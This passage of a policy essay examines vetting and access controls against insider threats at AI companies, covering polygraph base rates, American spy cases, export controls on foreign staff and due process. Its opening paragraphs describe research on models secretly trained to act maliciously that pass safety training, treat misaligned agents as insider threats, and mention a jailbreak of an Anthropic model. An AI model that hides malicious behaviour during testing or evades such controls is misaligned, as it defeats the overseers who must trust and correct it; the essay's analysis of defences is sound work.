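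However, a model may behave well in tests and badly later. Martin and Mercer cite research in which people deliberately trained models to act maliciously in secret, and safety training neither detected nor removed the behaviour. Such a model is like the patient spy, except that every copy of it shares the flaw. A company that deploys one bad model may therefore have thousands of bad agents the same day, whereas a bad engineer is only one person.

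Limits on access carry over to AI agents better than character checks do. A company could assign each agent a sensitivity level, start it at the lowest, log everything it does and make a named employee responsible for it. An agent also shouldn't count as one of the two people who must approve a dangerous operation, because the other approver might control it. The SL5 draft counts misaligned models as insider threats but leaves specific protections against them to later versions. It requires experiments run by AI systems to stay in confined environments, away from the weights.

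Some people who shape an agent's behaviour have hardly any access themselves. Martin and Mercer point out that many of those who fine-tune AI systems are poorly paid gig workers whose ethical values are largely unknown. A scheme that vets people only according to their own access would check these workers least, even though their judgements help determine how an agent with far more access will behave.

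## Whether vetting can tell who is dangerous

Spies and saboteurs are rare, and whichever kind of check investigators use, they can't find many of them without also accusing loyal people. If a company runs a deep check on the hundred people who can move its model weights and five fail, most likely all five are harmless. Premise 3, that vetting lowers the chance that a dangerous person holds access, can still be true.

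### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The clearest demonstration comes from a study of the polygraph, or lie detector, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while someone answers questions. An examiner infers from the changes whether the person is lying. The US Energy Department began using it in 1999 to look for spies among nuclear weapons scientists. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a National Research Council committee reviewing the science imagined testing 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies.

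The committee assumed a more accurate polygraph than it thought existed. If examiners used it to test one spy and one loyal employee, each chosen at random, the spy would get the more suspicious result nine times in ten. An agency would still have to decide how suspicious a result must be to count as a failure.

| | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
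| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20 |

With the strict threshold, the agency would investigate 1,606 people to find eight spies. With the lenient one, it would investigate only 41, but eight spies would keep their jobs. A more accurate test would reduce both false alarms and missed spies, whereas moving the threshold reduces one and increases the other.

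In a criminal investigation, people who failed the same polygraph would be much more likely to be guilty. If half of 10,000 suspects were guilty, 83% to 98% of those who failed would be, depending on the threshold. The National Research Council found that the share of guilty people in the group mattered more than the accuracy of the test. The assumed rate of ten spies in 10,000 may also be too high. The council counted one major spy caught among perhaps 100,000 agents in the FBI's history, though others may have gone undetected.

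Agencies seem to prefer the lenient threshold. In 8,784 counterintelligence polygraphs that the Defense Department reported in 2001, only 290 people, or 3%, reacted strongly or disclosed something substantive. An employer learns very little when someone passes such a test. In the lenient column of the table, a pass lowers the chance that an employee is a spy from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,250. Yet the council found a widespread belief among security officials, including some at the FBI, that passing cleared a person of suspicion. Officials who believe that may relax their other precautions.

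The evidence behind the polygraph is also thin. Nearly all of the 57 studies the council drew on asked about a specific recent event, such as a mock theft, in which volunteers have little to lose. Whether an employee has ever revealed a secret is a much vaguer question, and she may not be sure of the answer herself. Trained spies may also be able to control their reactions. The council concluded that agencies should not rely on the polygraph to screen employees, but it knew of no other technique that had proved more accurate.

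### The same arithmetic at an AI company

Suppose that five of the invented company's 5,000 staff are dangerous. The company uses a check that catches 60% of dangerous people and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, so it is about as accurate as the council's imaginary polygraph. In the first column below, everyone takes the check. In the second, only the 100 people with the most access take it, and they are as likely to be dangerous as anyone else. In the third, again only those 100 take it, but we assume that spies seek such posts, so one of the 100 is dangerous.

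| | All 5,000 staff | Top 100, same rate of danger | Top 100, one of them dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous people checked | 5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Dangerous people caught | 3 | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| Harmless people flagged | 250 | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that a flag is right | 1 in 84 | 1 in 84 | 1 in 9 |

(The fractions are averages over many such companies.)

Checking only the top 100 spares about 245 harmless people from being flagged. But a flagged engineer is no more likely to be dangerous than if everyone were checked, unless dangerous people are more common in the top 100. The check is twelve times as likely to flag a dangerous person as a harmless one, so a flag multiplies the odds that someone is dangerous by twelve. Most flags would be correct only if more than one person in 13 in the group were dangerous.

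After the FBI discovered in 2001 that one of its agents, Robert Hanssen, was a Russian spy, a government commission recommended polygraphs only for the staff who posed the greatest risk. It claimed that this would minimise the risk of false positives. The National Research Council pointed out that testing fewer people reduces the number of false positives but not the risk to any one honest person who takes the test.

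The Energy Department narrowed its polygraph programme. It planned to test 4,500 people instead of more than 20,000, according to an Albuquerque Journal editorial quoted by Zelicoff (2003). If the smaller group was as trustworthy as the larger one, the change would have removed over three-quarters of the false alarms, but the remaining ones would have been no easier to recognise. The newspaper wanted the testing to end because it gave a false sense of security. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed both expanding the programme and abolishing it among the options.

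Flagging fewer people matters a great deal to those involved, though. The CIA at one point effectively suspended several hundred officers with unresolved polygraph results, some for years. If the invented company investigated every flag in depth, at four a week, it would need more than a year to get through the 253 people flagged in the first column, but less than two weeks for the five or six in either of the others. The council advised treating a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for action against an employee, but a company can follow that advice only if it flags few people.

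The harm from a mistake also depends on the person's position. A company that wrongly rejects an applicant loses someone it has not yet trained, while one that wrongly removes a senior researcher may lose years of knowledge. But a missed spy can do more damage in a post with more access. The council thought this greater damage justified a stricter threshold for more sensitive posts, which would mean accusing a larger share of the people who are hardest to replace.

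### Americans who spied

Real spy cases offer another test of premise 3. The US Defense Department keeps a database of Americans who have spied or tried to, including both famous traitors and people whose offers to spy went straight to undercover FBI agents. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig 2017) analysed the 209 people in the database, drawing mostly on press reports and court papers.

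| Began spying | Held a clearance at the time | Held none | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 51 | 12 | 5 |
| 1980–1989 | 50 | 21 | 3 |
| 1990–2015 | 37 | 29 | 1 |

Two-thirds of the spies in the database, 138 people, held a clearance when they began spying, so the government had already approved them. This is not a failure rate for clearances, because the database leaves out the millions of cleared people who stayed loyal and any spies whom investigators turned away, and because people without clearances have fewer secrets to sell.

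The figures somewhat support the idea that danger is concentrated near the top. Of the 138, 95 held Top Secret clearances or higher, although most clearances are for lower levels. If a third of cleared people held Top Secret, that third was about four times as likely to spy as the rest. If the top 100 people at the invented company were dangerous at four times the company's average rate, about one flag in 22 would be right. That is better than one in 84 but still a poor basis for ending a career.

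Other figures in the database are evidence against vetting only the people with the most access. The share of spies without a clearance rose from 18% in the first period to 43% in the last, partly because prosecutors brought more cases over exports and unregistered work for foreign governments. About a third of the 62 people without clearances worked with an accomplice who had access to classified information. A spy at an AI company could likewise take a job that requires little vetting and befriend someone with more access.

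The circumstances of Herbig's cases suggest that many people decided to spy only after they were hired, though Herbig does not count how many already meant to. Half of those who began spying after 1990 were at least 40 years old. Sixteen of the 209 seem to have begun because of an immediate financial crisis and another 16 because of a conflict at work or with someone close to them. A third reportedly had trouble with debt, and a tenth had recently started an affair.

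Investigators can look for such signs, but the database has no comparison group, and many loyal people have debts and affairs. If overdue debts were about three times as common among spies as among other people, as they were among Connecticut's disciplined lawyers, finding them would raise the chance that an employee was dangerous from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 300. Money has also become a less common motive, falling from 45% of the people who began spying in the 1980s to 28% of those who began later. Two-thirds of the later group received no payment.

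Theories of why people spy have had a weak basis too. Intelligence officers often use the acronym MICE, for money, ideology, compromise and ego. Charney (2014), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, traces it to a Soviet defector's memoir and notes that the field at first relied more on conventional wisdom than on research. Charney, a psychiatrist who has worked with imprisoned spies, thinks an insider typically decides to spy after a failure he finds intolerable, such as a collapsing marriage (summarised by NOIR4USA). He has worked with only a few spies, but if he is right, a check at hiring often comes before there is anything to find.

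Some spies are already working for a foreign government when they apply for a job. A hiring check has its best chance of catching these people, but it missed both Ana Montes and Kendall Myers, who spied for Cuba. A fellow student recruited Montes for Cuban intelligence in the mid-1980s, and the Cubans trained her, partly with practice polygraphs, before she began her career at the Defense Intelligence Agency. She became its leading analyst on Cuba and spied for about 17 years. Myers looked for government work because his handlers told him to, and eventually held a Top Secret clearance at the State Department.

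Vetting doesn't always fail. Glenn Shriver, who took money from Chinese intelligence officers and then applied to the CIA, was arrested before the agency could hire him. Repeated checks have helped too. Jim Nicholson, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to Russia in June 1994 and failed a routine polygraph in October 1995, which led the FBI to watch him and arrest him a year later. By then he had betrayed the CIA trainees he had taught. The polygraph seems to have shortened his spying career, although he had already been spying for 16 months when he took it.

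### What the checks missed

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985 and passed polygraphs in 1986 and 1991. The secrets he sold led to the execution of at least ten people who were spying for the West. He paid $540,000 in cash for a house he could not have afforded on his salary and told colleagues that the money came from his wife's family, which nobody properly checked for years. His finances were a better clue than his polygraph results, but a credit check that looked only for debts would have missed him because he paid his bills.

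Hanssen spied on and off for more than twenty years and never took a polygraph at the FBI. The National Research Council thought that three tests over 15 years would probably not have exposed him before he did serious damage. He repeatedly searched the bureau's case files for his own name to see whether anyone suspected him. The computer system recorded those searches, but nobody reviewed the records.

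Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists a huge collection of secret documents in 2013. Officials later found gaps in his most recent background investigation, including a failure to follow up an earlier security problem. A more thorough investigator might have asked harder questions, but Snowden acted on a belief that the agency's surveillance was wrong, and he could have truthfully answered every question about debts or foreign relatives without revealing it. His job as a systems administrator also let him copy files that he didn't need to read.

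Jack Teixeira had a similar job, maintaining computer networks for an intelligence unit of the Air National Guard in Massachusetts. FBI agents arrested him in April 2023 for sharing secret documents on Discord, a chat service. He later pleaded guilty and received a 15-year sentence. At school, classmates had heard him talk about guns, petrol bombs and racial threats, and the local police had refused him a gun permit because of those remarks. His lawyer said the school had investigated thoroughly and let him return after a psychiatric evaluation.

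Jack Teixeira's background investigation turned up negative information. Officials considered it under the "whole person" approach and still gave him a Top Secret clearance, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members in wake of Discord* (2023). They did not routinely pass such details to an airman's unit. His unit then failed to respond properly to at least four security incidents, according to CBS News' *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed"*.

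It would be unfair to fault the investigators for not rejecting him outright, because many teenagers say alarming things and a rule that excluded them all would exclude many harmless recruits. But his supervisors might have taken the first incident more seriously if they had known about his past. As with Bruce Ivins, the warning never reached the people who controlled access.

### The people who never apply

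Defenders of vetting can reply that all this evidence comes from its failures. Someone with an undeclared bank account who reads the clearance questionnaire and decides not to apply will never appear in a database of spies, and neither will an employee who considers selling a secret but decides against it because her next review is a month away. If many people behave like this, the share of dangerous people whom vetting keeps out (*v*) could be much higher than we would infer from the number of arrests.

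The National Research Council accepted part of this reply. It thought the polygraph probably discouraged some bad applicants and some misconduct, and prompted some confessions. But it found strikingly little scientific evidence about deterrence, and noted that the effect depends on what people believe about the test. An agency that relies on deterrence therefore needs its staff to think the polygraph works better than it does. That belief may be hard to maintain in a company full of scientists who can read the council's report.

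Vetting also deters harmless people. A good researcher may turn down a job because she fears a false positive or doesn't want strangers asking about her marriage, and she doesn't appear in the statistics either. Anyone who credits vetting with deterring spies who never apply should also count the loss of these researchers.

A foreign intelligence service may be harder to deter than an individual. If it can't get its own applicant hired, it can approach a current employee. Vetting may still help by making the service's work slower and riskier.

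A company could measure whether vetting deters lesser offences, which are common enough to count. It might introduce annual checks in one department a year before another, then compare how many people in each copied files without permission or hid a second job. Fewer cases in the department with checks would show that the checks deter ordinary misconduct. That result would be weaker evidence about professional spies, whose employers train them to pass such checks.

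### Controls that don't depend on character

A company can also limit what a dangerous person could do without trying to identify one, most simply by giving fewer people access. If each of the 100 custodians at the invented company has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous, the chance that at least one is dangerous is about 9.5%. The check that catches 60% of dangerous people would lower that to about 3.9%. Cutting the number of custodians from 100 to 40 would also lower it to about 3.9%, and the company wouldn't have to accuse anyone. Doing both would lower it to 1.6%.

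The calculation assumes that a spy is as likely as anyone else to lose access in the cut, but a real spy would probably find reasons to stay on the list. The 40 people who remain would also have more work. Still, the military learned a similar lesson from the Teixeira case. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture in Unit of Airman* reports that the Air Force now examines whether people with clearances need the secret information they can reach.

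Two-person approval is more powerful in theory, because if one custodian in 1,000 is dangerous, a random pair has only a one in a million chance of both being dangerous. But people who betray secrets often know each other. In Herbig's database, friends or relatives brought in about a third of the recruited spies. A company should therefore use software to assign the second approver, because an engineer who picks her own may pick an accomplice or a friend who approves everything.

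The NSA turned to both controls after Snowden's leaks. Its director, Keith Alexander, announced a two-person rule for systems administrators in June 2013 and said two months later that the agency would cut their number by about 90%. The Pentagon's inspector general later found that the agency had not fully implemented the two-person rule and could not show that it had meaningfully reduced the number of people with privileged access. These controls can also fail through neglect, but an auditor can detect that by counting administrators and testing whether one person can copy a file alone, whereas no auditor can test whether an investigator has judged someone's loyalty correctly.

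Logs are useless if nobody reads them, as happened with Hanssen's searches, or if the alert comes too late, as in Linwei Ding's case at Google. They also produce false alarms, because engineers copy large files for many good reasons. But an alarm about a particular act is much easier to resolve than a doubt about someone's character. The company can ask the engineer why she copied the file and check her answer against her project and her manager's account.

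A log can also make vetting more accurate by narrowing down whom to check. Suppose ten people made copies that nobody can explain, and one of them is a thief. If the company applied its imperfect check to only those ten, a flag would be right more than half the time, compared with once in 84 when the company tested everybody. Testing criminal suspects differs from screening a whole workforce in the same way, which is a good reason to read the logs before questioning people.

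Despite these limits, vetting can still be worthwhile for the people with the most access. Suppose a theft of model weights would do $1 billion of harm, one custodian in 1,000 is dangerous, and a check keeps out 60% of dangerous custodians. Each check then prevents $600,000 of expected harm and costs $15,000. If each false accusation costs the company and the employee another $300,000, that adds about $15,000 per person checked, making the benefit about twenty times the total cost.

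But if having fewer custodians, requiring a second approver and reviewing logs carefully would already stop 95% of thefts, the same check prevents only $30,000 of harm, which is what it costs. A check that caught 10% of dangerous people would then be a waste of money. These figures are invented, and real companies don't know their own, but the example shows why a company, like a nuclear weapons site, should install its controls before deciding how deeply to vet.

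The case for deep vetting is strongest where controls depend on the person. Someone has to administer the approval software and the logs, and that person may be able to switch both off, as a systems administrator like Snowden might have done. A company can divide the work so that the person who manages approvals can't delete the logs, but a few people will still need enough access to repair each system when it breaks. Researchers with valuable ideas in their heads are another gap in the controls. Vetting may catch few of the dangerous people in either group, but the company has fewer alternatives to vetting for these groups.

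## Nationality as a ground for refusing access

Nationality is a tempting test of who may use a powerful AI model because checking a passport is quick and requires no judgement of anyone's character. In June 2026 the US government applied this test to access to two of Anthropic's models. The test also poses the most serious practical problem for premise 5, that vetting does less harm to staff, research and liberty than it prevents, because many of the people who build American AI are foreign nationals.

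### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, according to DW. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that they are the same underlying model. Anyone could use Fable 5, while Mythos 5, which has some safeguards lifted, went to far fewer customers.

Three days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter. It required the company to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", inside the United States or abroad, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Lutnick did not say why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak,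 or way around Fable's safeguards, that the company considered minor. Because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, it switched both models off for every customer. Its own foreign staff also lost access.

Nobody had accused those staff of anything. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, traces the order to a researcher at Amazon, whose chief executive passed the warning about the jailbreak to officials. An American hacker could have used the same jailbreak. Export law let the government act at once, but it sorts people by nationality whether or not nationality is relevant to the danger.

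On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 again, and the permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide by the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic's foreign staff had therefore gone two weeks without access to a model that some of them had presumably helped to build.

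According to Just Security, The Information reported that some officials had suggested going further by barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models altogether. Industry objections reportedly kept the idea out of the president's executive order of 2 June. The National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* notes that the order may not be read as authorising mandatory licences for AI models. Export controls rest on separate laws, so Lutnick could still demand a licence ten days later.

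By early December, neither the administration nor Congress appeared to have publicly revived the wider ban. Lau and colleagues report that after the Nvidia affair, members of Congress pushed instead for tighter chip controls. But the June settlement covered only two models, and Lutnick or a successor could send a similar letter about another model.

### Deemed exports

Lutnick's letter relied on a rule that has applied to engineers for decades. If an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign person in California, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. A company that needs a licence to send a chip design to Shanghai generally also needs one to let a Chinese citizen study it in San Francisco.

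Under this law, a foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident or protected refugee. Anthropic's statement used the looser phrase "foreign national", which in ordinary speech includes permanent residents. If the company had followed the letter's exact wording for its own staff, an engineer with a green card could have kept working.

Abdulrahman Alfozan, the Saudi engineer whom prosecutors accuse of bugging OpenAI, has been a permanent resident since 2020, according to the Los Angeles Times. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) gives his nationality in its headline, but export law would not have counted him as a foreign person, so a ban on foreign persons would not have kept him out. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi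 government*, reports that prosecutors now say he also uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones.

The United States has two main sets of export rules. The Commerce Department runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian technology with military uses. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and related technical data. An engineer who was born in China and is now only a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian under the EAR, which use her most recent citizenship. Under the ITAR, every citizenship she has ever held counts, so showing weapons data to her is also an export to China.

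Neither set of rules was designed for AI models that write new technical information on request. Published science is generally exempt, and most of what the models produce probably is too. But Just Security argues that some of their answers can qualify as controlled technology. Reddie adds that officials have not settled what counts as an export when people abroad query a model hosted on American servers.

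### Contacts instead of passports

Chipmakers, aircraft companies and universities employ many foreign engineers despite these rules. They use technology control plans, which set out in writing who may see controlled technology and on what conditions. The Commerce Department looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and regular self-evaluation. Under a good plan, most foreign employees never need a licence because they have no access to controlled technology.

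An AI company could write a plan that identifies the few jobs likely to produce controlled information and gives other staff a version of the model that refuses requests for it. The company would have to decide whom to trust among staff who fall in between, and Just Security recommends borrowing the test in section 126.18 of the ITAR.

Under that section, nationality alone does not bar someone from defence technology. The employer can rely on a security clearance from the country where it operates, or screen the employee for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries such as China, Russia and Iran. Such contacts include a home or salary in one of those countries and continuing contact with its agents or citizens, as well as the travel and business ties mentioned earlier. If the employer finds any, it must presume that the employee might pass the technology on, unless the State Department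 decides otherwise.

This test is fairer than a passport check, but it has two limits as a model. The section was written for foreign companies that receive American weapons technology, such as a British manufacturer with an Iranian-born engineer, so an AI company in San Francisco can copy the method but can't claim the exemption. The second limit is that almost every Chinese citizen has continuing contact with other Chinese citizens, including relatives, so an employer who applied the presumption mechanically would exclude nearly the same people as a ban would. The employer has to find out what kind of contact each person has, and with whom, which takes a trained investigator rather than a form.

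### A Chinese citizen who tests for weapons knowledge

Suppose a Chinese biochemist works for an AI company on a temporary visa. The company wants her to test whether an unreleased model could help someone make a biological weapon. It has vetted her thoroughly and found nothing wrong.

She is a foreign person, so the deemed-export rule applies. Her questions come from published papers, which are not controlled, but the model's answers may go beyond them. If the model produces an unpublished method that the EAR control, the company should already have had a licence. Each application covers one person and includes her résumé, and officials judge whether she might divert the technology. Exceptions exist for citizens of some partner countries, but there is no comparable exception for Chinese citizens. She must stay away from the controlled work while the application is pending.

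If the answer counts as weapons data under the ITAR, she can expect no licence, because the State Department's policy is to refuse them for Chinese nationals. The company can't know beforehand which kind of answer the model will give, because the test is meant to find that out.

Just Security advises keeping the biochemist off tests designed to draw out weapons information and letting her use the model for other work. She could test its mathematics, or build the software that runs the weapons tests as long as she doesn't read the results. The company loses little if it has other biochemists, but she may lose more, because a specialist who can't do the most important work in her field probably won't lead the team.

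Vetting would not affect this result, because her trustworthiness is not a criterion in the ITAR policy. Getting a green card would change it immediately, even though her parents, friends and opinions would be the same. Chinese applicants often wait years for one because US law limits how many employment-based green cards go to people born in any one country.

### How many researchers would a ban affect?

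No AI company publishes the nationalities of its staff. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, according to Just Security. That group is much larger than the one a ban on foreign persons would cover, because it includes naturalised citizens, permanent residents, and US-born people who studied abroad.

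The think tank MacroPolo counted researchers with papers at leading AI conferences and grouped them by the country of their first degree. Published accounts of its results disagree. Just Security says that 38% of all these researchers studied in China, up from 29% five years earlier, and dates the newer figure to 2024. Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA*, relaying the South China Morning Post, says that Chinese researchers make up 38% of top researchers working in the United States, up from 27% three years earlier, and Americans 37%. Antena 3's version matches the results MacroPolo published in 2024, which drew on a 2022 conference.

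A first degree is a poor guide to nationality. Alfozan, who studied at MIT, would count as American by this measure. Many conference authors also work at universities, so the figure does not describe AI companies. It still suggests that a rule against Chinese citizens could remove a large share of some research teams, and that a rule against all foreign persons could remove a larger share.

### The case for suspicion

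China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 gives American officials reason to worry because it requires citizens and organisations to support the state's intelligence work. *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026) reports that two Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Mike Lee, cited the law in June 2026 when they urged the energy secretary to restrict Chinese nationals at America's national laboratories. Chinese nationals had made more than 5,000 visits to the laboratories in the 2025 fiscal year, and the senators have introduced a bill, the GATE Act, to limit their access. A visit does not prove theft, but some of these laboratories design nuclear weapons, and the government has a stronger claim to choose who enters its own buildings than who works for a private company.

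The Chinese government can't easily enforce its intelligence law against an engineer in San Francisco, but it can put pressure on her through parents who still live in China. In 2017, people working for the Chinese government flew the elderly father of a former official from China to New Jersey to press his son to come home. A federal jury in Brooklyn convicted three men over that campaign in 2023. The campaign wasn't aimed at an employer's secrets, but a spy could use the same pressure to obtain model weights.

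China also restricts its own AI specialists. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. The next month The Information reported that some staff at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, could no longer travel abroad freely. The Chinese government evidently thinks these people have valuable knowledge, and it might be just as interested in an Anthropic researcher from China who went home for a visit.

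Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, said in an interview that he was 90% sure Chinese spies were already inside the two companies. Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy, called the claim irresponsible. Coxon knows the companies well, but his number is a guess, and even if he is right about the spies, they may not be Chinese citizens.

This kind of pressure depends more on where someone's family lives than on her passport. A naturalised American with parents in Shanghai is as exposed as a Chinese citizen, and more exposed than a Chinese citizen whose whole family has moved to Toronto. Other states apply pressure too. Constantin reports that a Russian faces charges of stalking staff at Palantir, an American software company. The Defense Department's database of spies covers only Americans, so all 209 people in it were American.

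Nationality is also a weak test by the arithmetic used earlier. Suppose that 1,500 of the invented company's 5,000 staff are foreign persons, and that they include four of its five dangerous employees, which is a harsh assumption. Barring all 1,500 would remove four dangerous people and 1,496 harmless ones, or one dangerous person in every 375 barred. Being foreign would raise the odds that someone is dangerous less than threefold, compared with twelvefold for the imperfect check in the earlier example.

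### The China Initiative

In November 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a programme to find and prosecute people who stole trade secrets or spied for China. In December 2021 MIT Technology Review published a database of the 77 cases it could identify. These cases had nearly 150 defendants, almost 90% of whom were of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of the defendants had pleaded guilty or been found guilty, but many others were abroad or still awaiting trial. Only a quarter of the cases included charges of economic espionage or stealing trade secrets.

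The initiative caught at least one real spy. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, had tried to obtain jet-engine technology from GE Aviation. A jury convicted him in 2021, and he received a 20-year sentence.

Its cases against university researchers, often over undisclosed ties to China, went much worse. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an MIT engineer and US citizen, with hiding Chinese affiliations when he applied for a government grant. They dropped the case in January 2022, after learning that the application had not required him to disclose the affiliations. Anming Hu, a professor at the University of Tennessee, went on trial over similar accusations. The jury could not agree, and a judge then acquitted him. AI companies that plan to question staff about foreign ties should word their questions precisely, because honest answers to vague questions can seem false.

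The US Justice Department ended its China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge, said he had found no prosecution motivated by bias. But he thought grouping the cases under China's name had given the impression that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to the country.

*Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), by the Princeton sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues, studied how Chinese-origin scientists responded. The researchers used affiliations on published papers to identify nearly 20,000 scientists of Chinese descent who had begun their careers in the United States and left between 2010 and 2021. The share of leavers who went to China rose from 48% to 67% over those years. The researchers also surveyed 1,304 Chinese-origin academics at American universities in the winter of 2021–22. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought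 about leaving, though 89% wanted to contribute to American leadership in science. Among those who had won federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more.

These findings do not prove that the China Initiative drove people out. Departures were already rising before 2018, China was offering better jobs, and the pandemic brought attacks on Asian Americans and long separations from family. Frightened academics may also have been more willing to answer the survey. AI researchers, who can earn far more in California than almost anywhere else, may be slower to leave than professors.

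Still, the survey suggests that suspicion of a nationality affects many people whom prosecutors never contact. This matters for security as well as fairness. Just Security notes that Beijing recruits researchers through programmes such as Qiming. If an American company bars a Chinese engineer from its models after she has learned how to train them, she has a new reason to accept an offer from one of these programmes.

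### What employers may lawfully do

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers with 15 or more staff from discriminating by national origin. It protects foreign workers as well as citizens and covers hiring, assignments and promotion. The Supreme Court held in 1973 that preferring citizens breaks this law only if its purpose or effect is to discriminate by national origin. A company that accepted French citizens but refused Chinese ones would find it hard to deny that it was discriminating in this way.

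Under the Immigration and Nationality Act, employers may not favor citizens over refugees, people with asylum or most permanent residents when hiring or firing. This rule does not protect people on work visas, although some courts have read an 1866 civil rights law as barring private discrimination against non-citizens generally.

| Engineer | Does the deemed-export rule apply? | Protected from citizenship-status discrimination in hiring? | Protected from national-origin discrimination? |
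|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen born in China | No | Yes | Yes |
| Saudi permanent resident | No | Usually; protection can lapse if the person doesn't apply for citizenship in time | Yes |
| Iranian refugee | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese citizen on a work visa | Yes | Not under the Immigration and Nationality Act | Yes |

Both acts allow exceptions for national security, but only where the government has imposed a requirement. Under Title VII, an employer may turn away someone who fails a security requirement under a federal statute or executive order. The Immigration and Nationality Act allows a citizenship rule if it is required by another law, a regulation, an executive order or a government contract. Lutnick's letter, while it was in force, would probably have justified keeping foreign persons away from the two models, but a company's own belief that Chinese engineers are risky would not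 justify doing so.

Some employers have read export law too broadly. General Motors paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle claims that it had demanded unnecessary documents from permanent residents as part of its export compliance. The same year, the Justice Department sued SpaceX for allegedly refusing to hire refugees and people with asylum, whom the export rules treat like citizens. The department dropped the suit in 2025, after the change of administration, so the courts never decided it.

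The safest course for an AI company is to ask everyone at the same access level, including Americans, the same questions about foreign ties, and to act on specific facts, such as an undisclosed payment from a foreign ministry. Asking only Chinese staff would risk a lawsuit and miss an American with a business partner in Riyadh.

NSPM-11 offers willing companies government help with vetting, but that help would not by itself expand what employers may legally do. If an agency warned a company about one engineer's contact with a spy, the company could act on her conduct. But an agency's advice against giving Chinese citizens access to model weights would probably not count as a requirement under either act, and a company that followed it would have to defend the decision in court as its own.

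## Due process, privacy and dissent

An engineer whom a company rejects because of her citizenship knows the reason, but one who fails a check on her character or loyalties may never learn what counted against her, so she can't correct a mistake. Of the drawbacks that must be weighed under premise 5, harm to liberty is the hardest to quantify. American courts have argued about it since the 1950s, often in cases about engineers and scientists employed by contractors.

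### An engineer and his unseen accusers

William Greene was general manager of ERCO, a Maryland company that made equipment for the armed forces, and had designed a rocket launcher for the Navy. The military had cleared him three times when a board revoked his clearances in December 1951 because he had associated with Communists and visited the Russian Embassy in the 1940s. Greene replied that the Communists were his ex-wife's friends and that he had gone to the embassy to sell ERCO's products. Other ERCO executives confirmed his account of the visits, and nobody questioned their clearances. A second board let him return to secret work, but the Navy secretary overruled it in April 1953 without a hearing. ERCO had no other work for him and let him go.

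Greene had been earning $18,000 a year. By 1954 he was earning $4,700 as an architectural draftsman, because he could not find a job in aeronautics without a clearance. A new board then heard his case, relying on statements from informants whom neither he nor the board's members had met. He received the final decision, another refusal, almost three years after the Navy secretary's letter.

In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in Greene's favour. Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that when the government seriously injures someone based on disputed facts, it must disclose its evidence so that the person can show it is untrue. But the Court decided only that neither Congress nor the president had authorised the defence department to take away people's jobs without that protection. It did not decide whether the Constitution would allow Congress or the president to authorise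 this. President Eisenhower responded in 1960 with an executive order that gave contractors' staff written reasons, a hearing and a chance to question most witnesses.

The government had argued that informants would stop talking if it identified them. AI companies could reasonably worry about this too, since an engineer may not report a colleague who will learn her name within a week. But this worry justifies withholding only the informant's name, not the accusation. Greene could explain his embassy visits only because someone had told him that the visits were the problem.

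### No right to a clearance

Thomas Egan worked as a labourer at a submarine base in Washington State where every job was sensitive. In 1983 the Navy refused him a clearance because of convictions for assault and illegal gun possession, and because he had left two earlier gun convictions off his application. It also cited his own statements that he had once had a drinking problem and spent 28 days in alcohol rehabilitation. Egan answered that alcohol had not been a problem for three years, and his supervisors vouched for him. The Navy removed him from his job before its appeals board ruled.

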